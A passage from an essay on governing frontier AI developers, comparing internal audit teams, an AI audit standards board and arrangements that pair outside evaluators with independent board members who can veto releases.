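A developer could also create a permanent team of auditors who work for the company but report to its board. Banks and listed companies have such teams to check whether their controls work, so directors don't have to rely on the managers who run those controls.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides audit work into three levels. Model-level audits check whether tests and safeguards are sound. They are the most direct, but they need scarce specialists, can delay releases, and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. System-level audits cover matters such as monitoring, access controls and incident response, so ordinary security auditors can do much of the work. Governance-level audits examine safety committees, release approvals and executives' power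 to override them. They cost the least and stay useful for longest.

A governance-level audit would be especially useful to outside members. Tasha McCauley testified that an account of ChatGPT's safety reviews was wrong, and a governance-level auditor could have checked that account for OpenAI's first board.

Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a team led by an employee, with outside specialists for particular audits. The employee can handle the most sensitive information, and the specialists bring skills and credibility. The board would approve a plan of audits, some more frequent than others. The paper cites an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so three could appear between annual audits.

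Internal auditors can probably see more than an evaluator on a six-week visit, but they still depend on the company for their pay and careers. Reporting to the board protects them only if the directors want to hear bad news. If executives dominate the board, an audit team may add little.

### Who should set the standards for audits?

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, are more sceptical of internal audits, which they think easily become "safety-washing", a show of safety without much substance. They prefer external audits but argue that these need credible standards. They don't consider standards written by the industry credible, and they think fixed rules soon become outdated.

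One of their examples is AutoGPT, an early 2023 program that linked several copies of a language model so that they could carry out multi-step plans. No internal audit had tested for this, because people had assumed that models which only produced text couldn't do it. A standard that listed the dangers known in 2022 wouldn't have included it either.

They therefore propose a permanent board that keeps revising how auditors should work, as similar bodies do in accounting and aviation. Auditors would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. They would also assess its safety culture, for instance by asking employees how seriously managers take safety, as aviation audits do.

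Such a board would address the lack of standards that OpenAI cited in its defence. Each assessor now negotiates its own terms with OpenAI, which can offer less to an organisation that badly wants access. A standards board could set minimum terms for all assessors, such as the right to interview any willing employee in private. Transluce will describe its working conditions using an existing standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, but that won't improve the conditions if they are poor.

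Manheim and colleagues recognise that industries have captured standards bodies before, so the board would need its own rules on membership and funding. The board also wouldn't decide on releases, so someone inside each developer would still have to read the audit and act on it.

### Four ways to combine evaluators and members

The table assumes that outside members have a consent rule, so a release needs their votes.

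| Arrangement | Access to evidence | Power to stop a release | Independence | Public reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Employees see what their jobs allow | Executives and directors only | None | Whatever the company publishes |
| Evaluators only | Deep, if the contract allows it | None, except through publicity | Good, unless they need the company's money or future access | An outside report with redactions |
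| Outside members only | Mostly what managers put in the file | A veto | Depends on who appoints, pays and can remove them | Votes and dissents, if the charter requires it |
| Both, with evaluators reporting straight to members | Deep, and members can ask for more tests | A better-informed veto | Best if the members choose the evaluators | An outside report as well as votes and dissents |

In the earlier example with shared briefings and a two-of-three rule, the file omitted the flaw in one of every eight unsafe cases, and 14.6% of unsafe releases got through. Suppose evaluators find half of the omitted flaws and tell the members directly. The file then misleads the members in only one case in 16, and the share of unsafe releases they approve falls to

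1/16 × 97.2% + 15/16 × 2.8% = 8.7%.

If the evaluators found every omitted flaw, the share would fall to 2.8%. But if they reported only to managers, who left the findings out of the file, the share would stay at 14.6%. Without outside members to report to, evaluators might find just as many flaws, but executives would decide whether to release the model despite them.

A developer could give the evaluator a contractual veto over a release. The evaluator would then share responsibility for the release and might be reluctant to report later that the release had been a mistake. It would also have to decide how much risk the public should bear, which its technical skills don't qualify it to do. Keeping the vote with the members leaves evaluators free to criticise the decision.

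OpenAI already has part of the combined arrangement. The Safety and Security Committee will receive Transluce's complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can take disputes about access or redactions directly to it. Because the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on internal-only models, the committee may be the only group outside management that sees them. The public would depend on the committee's members to act on those results, so the members' independence would matter more than if Transluce could publish everything.

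Christiano's standard is behaviour and results that outsiders can verify, so a vote by his own committee wouldn't be enough to vindicate OpenAI. He also wrote that developers can share evidence about risks and how well their protections work. Published evaluations would provide some of that evidence.

However, outsiders can often verify results only after a release, while a committee has to vote before it. Transluce's pilot isn't tied to a particular release, though the longer study planned for early 2027 would include information on how test results affect release decisions. For evaluators' findings to influence its vote on a model, the committee has to commission the work early enough and refuse to vote until the report arrives.
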